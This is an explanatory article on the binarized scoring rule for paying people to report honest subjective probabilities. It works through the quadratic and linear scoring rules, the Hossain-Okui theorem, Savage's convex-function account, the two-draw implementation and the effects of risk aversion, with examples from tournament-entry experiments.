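# Paying People to State Their Chance of Winning: The Binarized Scoring Rule

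## Why an honest probability has to be paid for with care

The binarized scoring rule is a method of paying people to state a probability. Experimental economists use it when they want to know how likely a person thinks an event is, but suspect that the person would answer carelessly or shade the answer if simply asked. The person's stated probability and whether the event happens together determine their chance of winning a prize of fixed size. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui named the method in 2013. It is one of a family of formulas called scoring rules, the best known of which comes from weather forecasting.

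*Cognitive Ability and Tournament Entry* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical use, a June 2015 experiment in South Korea with 456 adults: people born in the South, refugees from the North, and Korean-Chinese immigrants. Participants had five minutes to count the zeros in up to 20 small tables of zeros and ones. In one round they earned 1,000 won, about a dollar, per correct table. In another, each competed against a randomly drawn partner, and whoever had more correct tables earned 2,000 won per correct table while the other earned nothing. For the third round, participants drew a random bonus of 0 to 10 points to add to their own score, then chose which of the two schemes they wanted.

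Afterwards, participants knew their own score but not whether it beat their partner's. The experimenters then asked them for the chance that it did, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Those who had turned the contest down estimated the chance they would have had. Participants could earn a further 2,000 won for their answer under the binarized scoring rule.

Winning here is a binary event, meaning it either happens or does not (a random pick settled ties). A participant's subjective probability of winning is their own degree of belief that they won, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), so two players with the same score can have quite different subjective probabilities.

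### What the number is for

Only 45% of the refugees chose the contest, against 65% of the people born in the South. This gap may reflect differences in performance and confidence rather than a dislike of competing. The refugees had solved about two fewer tables per round, and they put their chance of winning at 60% on average, against 78% for the southerners. In a survey, they were more positive about everyday competition than the southerners were.

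The design goes back to *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (Niederle and Vesterlund, 2007), in which 40 women and 40 men added up two-digit numbers in groups of four. Participants chose between earning 50 cents per correct sum and entering a contest that paid the best of the four $2 per correct sum and the others nothing. Women and men solved almost the same number of sums, yet 73% of the men and 35% of the women entered the contest. Niederle and Vesterlund list four possible reasons: men may like competing more, be more overconfident, mind risk less, or mind less being told how they rank.

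Several of these reasons can explain the same choice. A participant who solved 14 sums had roughly a 47% chance of being the best in the group. Entering therefore gave a 47% chance of $28, while staying out gave a certain $7. The expected value of entering, which is the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it, was about $13. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, would enter. Of the participants who faced this gamble or a better one, eight of the twelve women and three of the twelve men stayed out.

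Perhaps those who declined were risk-averse, meaning that they would take a sure sum over a gamble with the same or even a somewhat higher expected value. Economists usually describe this with expected utility. Each amount of money has a utility, its worth to the person, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If every extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk-averse. But a participant who thought the chance of winning was only 20% would also stay out, even without being risk-averse, since 20% of $28 is $5.60, less than the sure payment. So would one who thought the odds were excellent but hated contests. Niederle and Vesterlund doubted that risk attitudes alone could produce so wide a gap, but they could not separate confidence from preferences without some measure of what people believed.

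In their measure, each participant guessed their own rank, from first to fourth, and earned $1 for a correct guess. Its advantage is that participants do best by naming the rank they think most likely, whatever their attitude to risk. But the answers are coarse. Someone who gives themselves a 90% chance of coming first and someone who gives themselves 40%, with 20% on each of the other ranks, will both say "first". In a two-person contest, participants only guess whether they won, and everyone who puts their chance above 50% says yes. Zhang and Ding make the same point about forecasters in *Scoring Rules*. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance and one who always thinks it certain will always place the same even-odds bets. To tell them apart, one has to ask for the probability itself.

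### Honest and accurate

A stated probability can be wrong in two ways. It is inaccurate if it differs from the real chance, and it is dishonest, as the word is used here, if it differs from what the person believes, whether through lying, carelessness or rounding. For example, a player might have a 40% chance of outscoring a randomly drawn partner but believe the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% would be honest but inaccurate, while reporting 40% out of modesty would be accurate but dishonest.

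To explain why people enter contests, a researcher needs their honest beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. The player based the decision on the 70%, so a researcher who received the more accurate figure of 40% would misread it. For this reason, *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), the standard survey of the methods, leaves the truth of beliefs out of its theory. Accuracy matters when the question is whether people are overconfident.

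The two also differ in how far anyone can check them. A single result shows little about accuracy, because a player with a true 70% chance still loses three times in ten, but accuracy can be checked with enough data. Choi and colleagues calculated how often each person's score would have beaten those of the other participants, and found that the stated chances were too low on average in all three groups, by 12 percentage points among the refugees and about 4 among the southerners. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made a similar comparison for 85 rain forecasts at the U.S. Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

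Neither comparison shows whether people reported what they believed. The refugees may have underestimated their chances, or they may have known them well enough and understated them. Outsiders can't observe beliefs directly, so experimenters usually test honesty with an induced probability, which is one they set and announce themselves. For example, they show people how many black and white chips are in a bag, ask for the chance of drawing a black one, and check whether people report the right number.

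### Paying nothing for the answer, and paying too simply

In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's subjective probabilities by offering them bets. The alternative is to ask people for their probabilities and pay everyone the same amount.

Under a flat fee, a player who believes the chance of winning is 70% earns the same by reporting 70% as by reporting 10%. A player who wants to seem modest, or to make the earlier choice of scheme look sensible, can therefore misreport without losing money, and a bored player can type 50.

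The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, asked 1,000 Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. For half of them, no money depended on that forecast. The others could earn up to $10, with the bonus halving for every percentage point of error, and the researchers set the amounts so that the two groups' expected earnings were about equal. The average forecast was 6.1% without the bonus and 2.7% with it, while professional forecasters expected 2.1%. People with money at stake also rounded less and relied less on what they thought inflation had just been. This looks more like the result of greater care, and so probably better beliefs, than of less lying, since few people have a reason to misstate their view of inflation. Drobot and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from earlier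 studies of recession odds and unemployment forecasts, which found no significant effect of such pay.

If pay is to depend on the answer, the obvious scheme is to pay 1 unit of money for each percentage point that the person placed on what happened. It seems fair, and it fails badly. Suppose the player believes the chance of having won is 70% and reports *x*%. A win earns *x* units and a loss earns 100 − *x*. The expected payment is

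0.7*x* + 0.3(100 − *x*) = 30 + 0.4*x*.

The expected payment rises with *x* all the way to 100. The honest report of 70 earns 58 units on average, while a report of 100 earns 70. For a general belief *p*, written as a fraction, each added percentage point changes the expected payment by 2*p* − 1 units. A risk-neutral player should therefore report 100% if *p* is above one half and 0% if it is below. At exactly one half, every report is equally good. Because the other beliefs all lead to a report of 0% or 100%, the researcher again gets only a yes-or-no answer, now stated as a probability.

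Drobot and colleagues used this scheme for another question, which asked people to spread probability over ranges of inflation and paid them $10 times the share they had put on the range that came true. They acknowledge that honest reporting is not optimal under it, but preferred it for its simplicity because some earlier experiments suggest that people may answer better under a plain payment they understand than under a correct one they do not. The arithmetic cannot settle whether this is true. It shows only that a participant who understood the plain payment and cared about expected money would have put all the probability on the most likely range.

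### Brier's squared error as a payment

The linear scheme fails because each step towards certainty adds the same amount to the penalty for being wrong. A better formula has to make each step add more than the last.

Some vocabulary helps here. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and a result into a score. It is a proper scoring rule if the expected score is highest when the report equals the person's true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Write S(*x*, win) and S(*x*, loss) for the scores of a report *x*. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give the condition for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes it comes to

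*p* S(*p*, win) + (1 − *p*) S(*p*, loss) ≥ *p* S(*x*, win) + (1 − *p*) S(*x*, loss)

for every *x*, with equality only at *x* = *p*. A flat fee satisfies the inequality in the emptiest way, since both sides are always the same, so it is proper without being strictly proper. The linear scheme violates it.

Properness is a property of a scoring formula, but whether a person should answer honestly also depends on what they want. Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible when honest reporting is best for the person, given stated assumptions about their preferences. A strictly proper rule that pays its score in money is incentive-compatible for a risk-neutral person. Showing that it is incentive-compatible for other people requires a separate argument.

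Brier, a meteorologist, worried that forecasters graded by a formula might find it easier to study the formula than the weather. He wanted a grade that left them nothing to gain from "hedging" or "playing the system", so he used the squared error. If the report is *x*, as a fraction, the prediction error is (1 − *x*)² when the event happens and *x*² when it does not. Brier wrote that a forecaster who reported only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". He added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles the number; later authors mostly halve it again.

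Brier graded forecasts without paying for them. The quadratic scoring rule turns his grade into a payment, which is a fixed sum minus an amount proportional to the error. Suppose the payment is 100 units minus 100 times the prediction error. Here is how that works out for the player who believes 70%, alongside the linear scheme.

| Report | Linear: expected payment | Quadratic: payment after a win | Quadratic: payment after a loss | Quadratic: expected payment |
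|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 54 | 84 | 64 | 78 |
| 70% | 58 | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 80% | 62 | 96 | 36 | 78 |
| 90% | 66 | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Raising the report from 50% to 60% adds 9 units to the payment after a win and takes 11 from the payment after a loss, which is a good trade for someone who thinks a win is more than twice as likely as a loss. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds 1 and takes 19. Zhang and Ding describe the quadratic rule as the linear payment plus a penalty that keeps people from reporting the end of the scale, and the last column shows the effect of this penalty. It also shows that the average payment falls slowly near its maximum, where a report 10 points from the player's true belief lowers it by only one unit.

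Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves it proper, so an experimenter can choose amounts that fit the budget and never leave a participant owing money. For example, Neyman and Roughgarden use a version in which a 70% report scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it does not. Multiplying those scores by 50 and adding 50 gives the 91 and 51 in the table.

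Schlag and colleagues call the quadratic rule by far the most used way of eliciting probabilities, but it makes honest reporting the best choice only for risk-neutral players. A risk-averse player does better by reporting a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because that narrows the gap between the payment after a win and the payment after a loss. Hossain and Okui's rule keeps Brier's squared error but uses it to set the chance of winning one fixed prize, so players can no longer narrow the gap between payments by changing their report.

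## The payment rule step by step, and why the true belief gives the best chance

Choi and colleagues applied the binarized scoring rule in five steps. Each participant reported a probability *x* of having beaten their partner. The experimenters then matched the partners and learned who had won. They computed the prediction error, which is (1 − *x*)² after a win and *x*² after a loss. A computer drew a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Participants whose error was smaller than that number received 2,000 won, and the others received nothing.

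The Korean slides use a report of 20% as an example. If the participant won the contest, the prediction error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the participant lost, it is 0.2² = 0.04, which is small because someone reporting 20% expects to lose. If the computer then draws 0.5, a participant who lost the contest gets the 2,000 won and one who won the contest does not. This payment is for the forecast and is separate from the pay for the contest.

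Choi and colleagues told participants that what mattered was "how close your guess is to the real outcome", and described the prediction error as "a chance of your guess being wrong". Neither phrase quite fits the rule. The real outcome is a win or a loss, which corresponds to 100% or 0%, so a participant who took closeness literally might have reported 100% or 0%. A prediction error of 0.64 is the chance that someone who reported 20% and then won misses the prize, not the chance that the 20% guess is wrong.

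### From a prediction error to a chance of the prize

The draw is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the chance that it lands in a given part of that range equals the length of that part. The numbers above a prediction error *e* cover a length of 1 − *e*, so a participant with that error gets the prize with probability 1 − *e*.

For the report of 20%, this gives a 36% chance of the prize after a win and a 96% chance after a loss. An error of 0 brings the prize for certain, and an error of 1 rules it out. (The draw could in principle equal the error exactly, but for a draw with unlimited decimals the probability of that is zero.)

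These chances match the payments under the quadratic scoring rule, with units replaced by percentage points. A report of 70% earned 91 or 51 units under that rule, depending on the outcome. Here it gives a 91% or 51% chance of receiving the same 2,000 won.

At the time of reporting, the player does not know which of the two cases applies. If *p* is the player's belief that they won, the overall chance of the prize is the average of the two chances, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*:

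chance = *p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *x*²] = 1 − [*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²].

The last bracket is the expected prediction error. Multiplied out, it is *p* − 2*px* + *x*². Adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into *p* − *p*² + (*x* − *p*)², and so

chance = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)².

Of the two terms subtracted from 1, *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the player's own uncertainty, and the report doesn't affect it. It is largest, at 0.25, for someone who thinks a win and a loss equally likely, and it is zero for someone who is certain. The other term, (*x* − *p*)², is the squared distance between the report and the belief, and the player controls it completely.

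Here are the numbers for the player who believes 70%.

| Report | Error after a win | Error after a loss | Overall chance of the prize | Expected prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 1,500 won |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 78% | 1,560 won |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 79% | 1,580 won |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 78% | 1,560 won |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 75% | 1,500 won |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 70% | 1,400 won |

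A square is never negative, and it is zero only when the number squared is zero. So the chance of the prize is highest only when *x* = *p*, whatever *p* is. The chance of the prize is therefore a strictly proper score.

The same result follows from asking when the player should stop raising the report. Raising the report *x* slightly increases the chance of the prize after a win at a rate of 2(1 − *x*) and reduces it after a loss at a rate of 2*x*. The player weights the gain by *p* and the loss by 1 − *p*. For someone who believes their chance of winning is 70%, the weighted gain at a report of 60% is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the weighted loss is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, so a higher report improves their chance of the prize. At a report of 80%, the gain is 0.28 and the loss is 0.48, so a lower report is better. The gain and loss are equal only when *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives *x* = *p*.

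As far as players can tell, their best report is what they believe, even when that belief is wrong. If the real chance is 40%, this player's honest report of 70% brings the prize with probability 1 − 0.24 − 0.09 = 67%, while a report of 40% would have brought it with probability 76%. The player can't act on this, because 70% is the best report given their belief. But a more accurate belief would have given them a better chance of the prize, so the rule also gives people some reason to think before they answer.

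### How little a misreport costs

That reason is weak because the average payment falls slowly near its maximum, as it does under the quadratic rule. With 2,000 won at stake, a misreport of 10 points lowers the average by 20 won, or about two US cents. Someone who types 50% to save effort loses 80 won on average. Rounding 73% to 70% costs less than 2 won.

Misreporting lowers the chance of winning by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the report and the true belief. A misreport twice as large therefore lowers it four times as much, and errors of 30 points or more begin to lower it noticeably. The loss doesn't depend on where the belief lies, so reporting 20% instead of 10% lowers the chance by the same one percentage point as reporting 80% instead of 70%.

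The honest report is provably the best one, but it isn't necessarily much better than nearby reports, and the size of that difference may matter more to a tired participant. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that most people who choose directly among the rule's incentives do not pick the one that theory predicts.

### Why the error has to be squared

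Squaring the error looks like an arbitrary complication, and an experimenter who wanted simpler instructions might be tempted to use the plain distance between the report and the result. The error would then be 1 − *x* after a win and *x* after a loss, and the rest of the procedure could stay the same. The chance of the prize becomes

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*x*.

This is the linear scheme's expected payment expressed as a chance of winning, so everyone with a belief above one half should again report 100%. The random draw does not fix a bad measure of error, because it does not change the incentive that the measure creates.

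Other powers fail more subtly. Suppose the experimenter raises the distance to a power *k* greater than 1. The best report then satisfies

[*x*/(1 − *x*)]^(*k* − 1) = *p*/(1 − *p*),

and only *k* = 2 makes this *x* = *p* for every belief. With the distance cubed, a player who believes 70% does best by reporting about 60%. With a power of 1.5, the best report is about 84%. A researcher who paid by cubed errors and had perfectly rational participants would conclude that people are timid.

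Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, compare squared and absolute distance in a more general setting, where people guess a number, such as how many tables their partner solved. Squared distance leads them to report the mean of the values they think possible, and absolute distance leads them to report the median, the value with as much probability below it as above. For a contest, a win can be counted as 1 and a loss as 0. The mean is then *p*, the number the researcher wants, while the median is 1 for anyone who thinks a win more likely than a loss and 0 for anyone who thinks the opposite.

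### Savage's account of proper rules

Squared error is one of many formulas that give the true belief the best chance. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described what they all have in common, which is easiest to see in a picture.

Someone who reports 70% has a 91% chance of the prize after a win and a 51% chance after a loss. If they believe their chance of winning is *p*, their overall chance of the prize is 0.51 + 0.40*p*, which is a straight line in *p*. Every report has its own line. The line for a report of 50% is flat at 75%, and the line for a report of 100% rises from 0% to 100%. Choosing a report means choosing a line, and a person with belief *p* wants the line that is highest at *p*.

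An honest person with belief *p* gets a chance of *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). Plotted against *p*, this is a bowl-shaped curve that falls from 100% at *p* = 0 to 75% at *p* = 0.5, then rises back to 100% at *p* = 1. The line for the 70% report is tangent to the curve at *p* = 0.7, where both are at 79%, and lies below it everywhere else. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the line is at 71% and the curve at 75%. The line for every other report also touches the curve only at the belief that the report names. Reporting *x* when the true belief is *p* therefore lowers a person's chance by (*x* − *p*)².

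Mathematicians call a bowl-shaped curve convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never dips below it. It is strictly convex if it also has no straight pieces. Savage's result is that every proper rule has such a curve behind it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the rigorous version. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside some conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function *G* with

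S(*x*, win) = *G*(*x*) + (1 − *x*)*G*′(*x*),

S(*x*, loss) = *G*(*x*) − *x* *G*′(*x*),

where *G*′ is the slope of *G*, or, at a kink, the slope of some line that touches the curve there without crossing it. The rule is strictly proper exactly when *G* is strictly convex.

If a rule is proper, the honest score at each belief is the highest of all the straight lines at that point. The honest scores therefore form the upper edge of those lines, which is always convex. Conversely, if someone starts with a convex curve and builds the scores from its tangents, no other report can beat the honest one, because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it.

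The formulas also let us build a payment rule from a chosen *G*. For *G*(*x*) = 1 − *x* + *x*², the slope is 2*x* − 1. Putting both into the first formula gives 2*x* − *x*², which equals 1 − (1 − *x*)², the chance of the prize after a win. The second formula gives 1 − *x*², the chance after a loss. A different bowl-shaped *G* would give a different proper rule.

The picture also shows the fault in the linear scheme. Its lines all cross at one point, where the belief and the chance of winning are both 50%. Above a belief of 50%, the line for a report of 100% is the highest, and below it, the line for a report of 0% is. The upper edge is therefore a V, and the line for a report of 70% lies below it everywhere except at the tip.

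Some of these ideas predate Savage. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern definition of properness, in 1956. Like Brier, Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties to minimize, so their curves are shaped like domes, while Savage's are shaped like bowls.

### How steep the incentive can be

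If a misreport lowers the chance of winning by the gap between a curve and its tangent, then a curve that bends more sharply makes that loss larger. An experimenter could look for such a curve, but a single fixed prize leaves little room for a sharper bend.

Subtracting Savage's second formula from the first shows that the slope *G*′(*x*) equals the score after a win minus the score after a loss. When the scores are chances of a prize, both lie between 0 and 1, so the slope must lie between −1 and 1. The slope of the binarized rule's curve already uses this whole range, rising at a constant rate from −1 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1. A rule that punished misreports more severely for people who believe about 70% would therefore have to punish them less at some other beliefs. To punish misreports more severely at every belief, the experimenter has to offer a larger prize.

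Because the bend is spread evenly, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score by the same amount whatever the true belief. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage proved a converse for yes-or-no events. If reporting 80% while believing 70% loses as much as reporting 70% while believing 80%, and the same holds for every other pair, then the loss must be proportional to the squared distance between report and belief. Up to a change of scale, the quadratic rule is the only proper rule with this property.

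An uneven spread can still be useful when the experimenter cares about effort. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) distinguishes the incentive to report the belief one has, which all proper rules provide, from the incentive to put effort into forming a better one, which is stronger under some rules than others. For example, suppose a player would say 50% without thinking, but after a minute's thought would arrive at either 30% or 70%, with both equally likely. Under the binarized scoring rule, that minute of thought raises the player's chance of the prize from 75% to 79%.

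Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the rule that pays most for such effort when scores must stay within fixed limits. For a single quantity, the best curve is a V with its tip at the belief the person would hold without effort. For the player who starts at 50%, this is the V from the linear scheme. The player effectively bets the whole prize on the likelier side, and the minute's thought raises the chance of winning it from 50% to 70%, five times the gain under the squared error. But the rule pays the same for a report of 70% as for one of 95%, so the researcher learns only which side of 50% the player's belief is on. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for a known situation, but that it comes within a constant factor of the best a designer could do without knowing where people start.

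### Hossain and Okui's theorem

The derivation for a contest is a special case of a result that Hossain and Okui proved in a working paper, first dated December 2009, and published in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). In their setup, the person can report anything about an uncertain quantity *X*, such as a probability, a mean, a median, or even a whole distribution. The experimenter chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far the report was from what happened. The person receives payment *A* if the loss is smaller than the draw and payment *B* otherwise.

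Their Theorem 1 rests on these conditions:

- The person follows expected utility and prefers *A* to *B*.
- The draw is uniform between 0 and some upper limit *M*, and independent of *X*.
- The loss is never negative and always stays below *M*.

Under these conditions, the reports that maximize the person's expected utility are exactly the reports that minimize the expected loss.

The proof is short. Write *u*(*A*) and *u*(*B*) for the utilities of the two payments. Since only these two payments can occur, expected utility is

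*u*(*B*) + [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)] × (probability that the loss is below the draw).

The difference *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) is a positive number that the report can't change. It will differ between a risk-averse person and a gambler, but both do best by making the probability of getting *A* as large as possible. For any result, the probability that a uniform draw between 0 and *M* exceeds the loss is 1 − loss/*M*. Averaged over the results the person considers possible, it is 1 − (expected loss)/*M*, which is largest when the expected loss is smallest.

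For the contest, *X* is 1 or 0, the loss is the squared prediction error and *M* is 1. The expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², which is smallest when the report *x* equals the true belief *p*. Hossain and Okui present the idea as a general form of a 1979 proposal by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf to pay people in experiments with tickets for a two-outcome lottery, so that attitudes to risk don't matter.

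The theorem's only requirement for the payments is that the person prefers *A* to *B*, so *B* need not be zero. When Hossain and Okui tested the rule on students in Japan, *A* was a gain of 600 yen and *B* a loss of 200 yen. Because the two differed by 800 yen, a misreport of 10 percentage points cost a student 8 yen on average, or about ten US cents at the time.

#### Why the draw has to cover every possible loss

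The rule works only if the loss stays below *M*. The chance of winning equals 1 − loss/*M* only when the loss is within the range of the draw. Beyond that range, the chance is zero however large the loss is.

Suppose an experimenter wants to pay out fewer prizes and draws numbers between 0 and 0.25. A player who believes 70% and reports 70% has an error of 0.09 after a win, which gives a 64% chance of the prize, and an error of 0.49 after a loss, which gives none. The overall chance is 0.7 × 64%, or about 45%. Since a loss already gives no chance of the prize, the player loses nothing by reporting a higher number. A report of 100% guarantees the prize after a win, which raises the overall chance to 70%. With the narrower draw, the player again does best by betting on the likelier outcome instead of reporting the true belief.

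A range that is too wide does less harm. With draws between 0 and 2, the honest report is still the unique best one, but every difference between reports is half as large, and the misreport of 10 points costs half a percentage point. A range from 0 to 1 is the narrowest that covers every possible squared error of a probability, and so it gives the strongest incentive. (A report of 100% followed by a loss has an error of exactly 1, which touches the limit without doing damage, because the formula correctly gives a chance of zero.)

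The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a report *x* a loss of −log *x* if the event happens. This loss grows without limit as *x* approaches 0, so no finite range of draws can cover every possible loss. The same problem arises when people guess a quantity such as next year's profit, which could be almost anything.

Hossain and Okui also prove that, for squared errors in such guesses, the best report approaches the mean as the range of the draw grows, provided extreme values are rare enough. If the distribution is also symmetric around its mean, the best report equals the mean once the range is large enough. They relied on this result when students in Hong Kong estimated a fictitious company's earnings per share from ten analysts' forecasts. The draw ran from 0 to 6, and the squared error of the best possible estimate had only about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 6.

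### Two draws in place of a formula

Participants in Choi and colleagues' study had to understand the formula (1 − *x*)² in their instructions. Wilson and Vespa found a way to run the same rule without a formula, which they describe in a November 2016 note, *Paired-Uniform Scoring*.

In one example, the experimenter secretly picks one of two bags, R or Y, with equal probability. Bag R holds two red chips and one yellow, and bag Y holds two yellow chips and one red. Participants see one chip from the chosen bag and then state the chance, from 0 to 100, that the bag is R. The computer independently draws two numbers between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The participant gets $5 if the bag is R and the reported number is larger than at least one of the draws, or if the bag is Y and the reported number is smaller than at least one of them.

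A report exceeds the smaller of the two draws if it exceeds at least one of them, and it is below the larger if it is below at least one. If the participant reports a fraction *x* and the event happens, they miss the prize only if both draws land above *x*. Each draw does so with probability 1 − *x*, and the draws are independent, so both do with probability (1 − *x*)². The chance of the prize is therefore 1 − (1 − *x*)². If the event does not happen, the participant misses the prize only if both draws land below *x*, which has probability *x*², so the chance of the prize is 1 − *x*².

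These are the same chances as under the binarized scoring rule, for each result and every report. The overall chances are therefore also the same for any belief, and the honest report is best for the same reason. In the example of the 20% report, 0.64 is the probability that two draws are both above 20, and 0.04 is the probability that both are below it.

The chance of missing the prize is a square because the rule uses two draws, the only number that makes honesty best for every belief. With one draw, the chance of the prize would be *x* if the event happens and 1 − *x* if it does not, which is the linear scheme again. With three draws, and a prize for beating at least one, the chance of missing would be a cube, and a participant who believes the event has a 70% chance would do best to report about 60%.

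The instructions need careful wording. Wilson and Vespa's sample text promises $5 if the reported number is "larger than either of the two draws", where "either" has to mean at least one. Many readers would take it to mean both. A participant who read it that way and believed the chance was 70% would expect to win the prize with probability 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 37% by reporting 70%, and with probability 70% by reporting 100%. An attentive participant who misread this one word would therefore have good reason to report an extreme. Wilson and Vespa's formal statement avoids the problem by using "at least one".

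The economist Franklin Allen had described an equivalent method in 1987. It uses a single draw, in which low numbers are more likely if the event happens and high numbers are more likely if it does not. The draw has the same distribution as the smaller of two uniform draws in the first case and the larger of two in the second. Allen's method therefore gives the same chances as the two-draw version, but the experimenter has to explain the uneven draws. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines a scoring rule as binarized if it pays in lotteries over two fixed sums, so both methods qualify.

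Wilson and Vespa also describe a version for field surveys, in which people choose among probability intervals and the interviewer rolls two ten-sided dice.

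## What the rule assumes about the person, and which rules assume less

Hossain and Okui's theorem requires only that *u*(prize) be larger than *u*(no prize), because a participant can receive only one of two payments. Under the quadratic scoring rule, every report leads to different sums of money, so the shape of the utility function matters a great deal.

### What risk aversion does to a money payment

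Suppose a player believes they have an 80% chance of having won, and their utility is the square root of the payment. Under the quadratic rule with 100 units at stake, an honest report pays 96 units after a win and 36 after a loss, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 9.80 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.04. A report of 74% pays about 93 units after a win and 45 after a loss. This lowers the average payment slightly, from 84 units to 83.6, but raises the expected utility to 9.07, because the 9 units gained after a loss add more to expected utility than the 3 units given up after a win take away.

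The best report balances the utility gained after a win against the utility lost after a loss:

0.8(1 − *x*)/√(2*x* − *x*²) = 0.2*x*/√(1 − *x*²).

The solution is *x* = 0.737, or about 74%. The same player would report a belief of 60% as about 58%, 70% as 65% and 90% as 83%. Reports of beliefs below 50% are too high by the same amounts, so 20% becomes 26%. This pull towards 50% is called center bias.

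Under the quadratic rule, risk-averse people report chances closer to 50% than they believe. This defeats much of the purpose of asking, which is to separate confidence from attitudes to risk. If the women in an experiment are as confident as the men but more risk-averse, and most players think they won, the quadratic rule will make the women look less confident.

Frank Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small, but this doesn't help the square-root player. Dividing every payment by 100 divides every square root by 10, so the best report is still 74%. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich that smaller stakes reduce the bias only for people whose relative risk aversion (their reluctance to gamble a given fraction of a sum) grows with the size of the sum, and increase it for people whose relative risk aversion shrinks. Armantier and Treich's own subjects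 had growing relative risk aversion, so low pay helps somewhat in practice, but it also weakens the reason for paying at all.

An experimenter who knew the utility function could cancel it out in advance. For the square-root player, that means squaring the scores, so that 0.96 and 0.36 become 0.92 and 0.13, and paying 92 or 13 units. The player's square root turns them back into scores for which honesty is best. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work this out in full for exponential utility, −e^(−θ*z*), where *z* is the payment and θ measures risk aversion. They replace each payment *z* with e^(−θ*z*) and prove that a rule is proper for this person exactly when the transformed payments are the tangents of a positive, dome-shaped curve. This is Savage's picture turned upside down, because a person with this utility wants the transformed payment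 to be small. As θ approaches zero, the limit of such rules is a proper rule for a risk-neutral person.

But the experimenter has to know θ, and participants differ. In 2009, Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed measuring the distortion instead. They used the quadratic rule to ask people about dice with known probabilities, drew a curve relating true probabilities to reports, and used it to convert later reports back into probabilities. A 74% from the square-root player would become 80% again. The procedure takes many extra questions, and it fails for people who answer 50% for a range of probabilities, because the experimenter can't tell which probability a given 50% stands for. Offerman and colleagues found many such people.

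### Why no scheme of sure payments works for everyone

In *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove that no single table of payments suits all risk attitudes when each combination of report and result pays a definite sum.

The quadratic rule shows why. At an honest report of 80%, raising the report by one percentage point adds 0.4 units after a win and takes away 1.6 after a loss. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, both come to 0.32, so a risk-neutral player has no reason to change the report. A player who values an extra unit more when holding the 36 paid after a loss than when holding the 96 paid after a win gives the loss more weight and lowers the report. The experimenter could adjust the payments so that this player reports honestly, but then the risk-neutral player would not. The same payments can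 work for both players at a given report only if the payments after a win and after a loss are equal there. Schlag and van der Weele show that in any rule that elicits probabilities from everyone, the gap between the two payments has to grow with the report, so they can be equal at one report at most.

Liu and Saona look for rules that are proper for every value of θ at once and find only two kinds, apart from some freedom at reports of exactly 0% and 100%. In the first, the payment doesn't depend on the report, as with a flat fee. The second pays a fixed higher sum when the outcome that the person called more likely occurs and a fixed lower sum when it doesn't. This is a simple bet, so the researcher learns only which side of 50% the belief is on. Liu and Saona credit Nicolas Lambert with a similar result in 2011 for a much broader class of preferences, and with the idea of getting around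 this limit by randomizing over fixed prizes.

### Paying in lottery tickets

In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying people in chances of a prize instead of money. Expected utility is an average weighted by probability, so ten tickets out of a hundred for one prize are worth exactly ten times as much as one ticket, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Someone collecting tickets should therefore behave as a risk-neutral person does when collecting money. The origin of the idea is a little unclear, because Smith wrote that he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, while Savage credited Smith in 1971.

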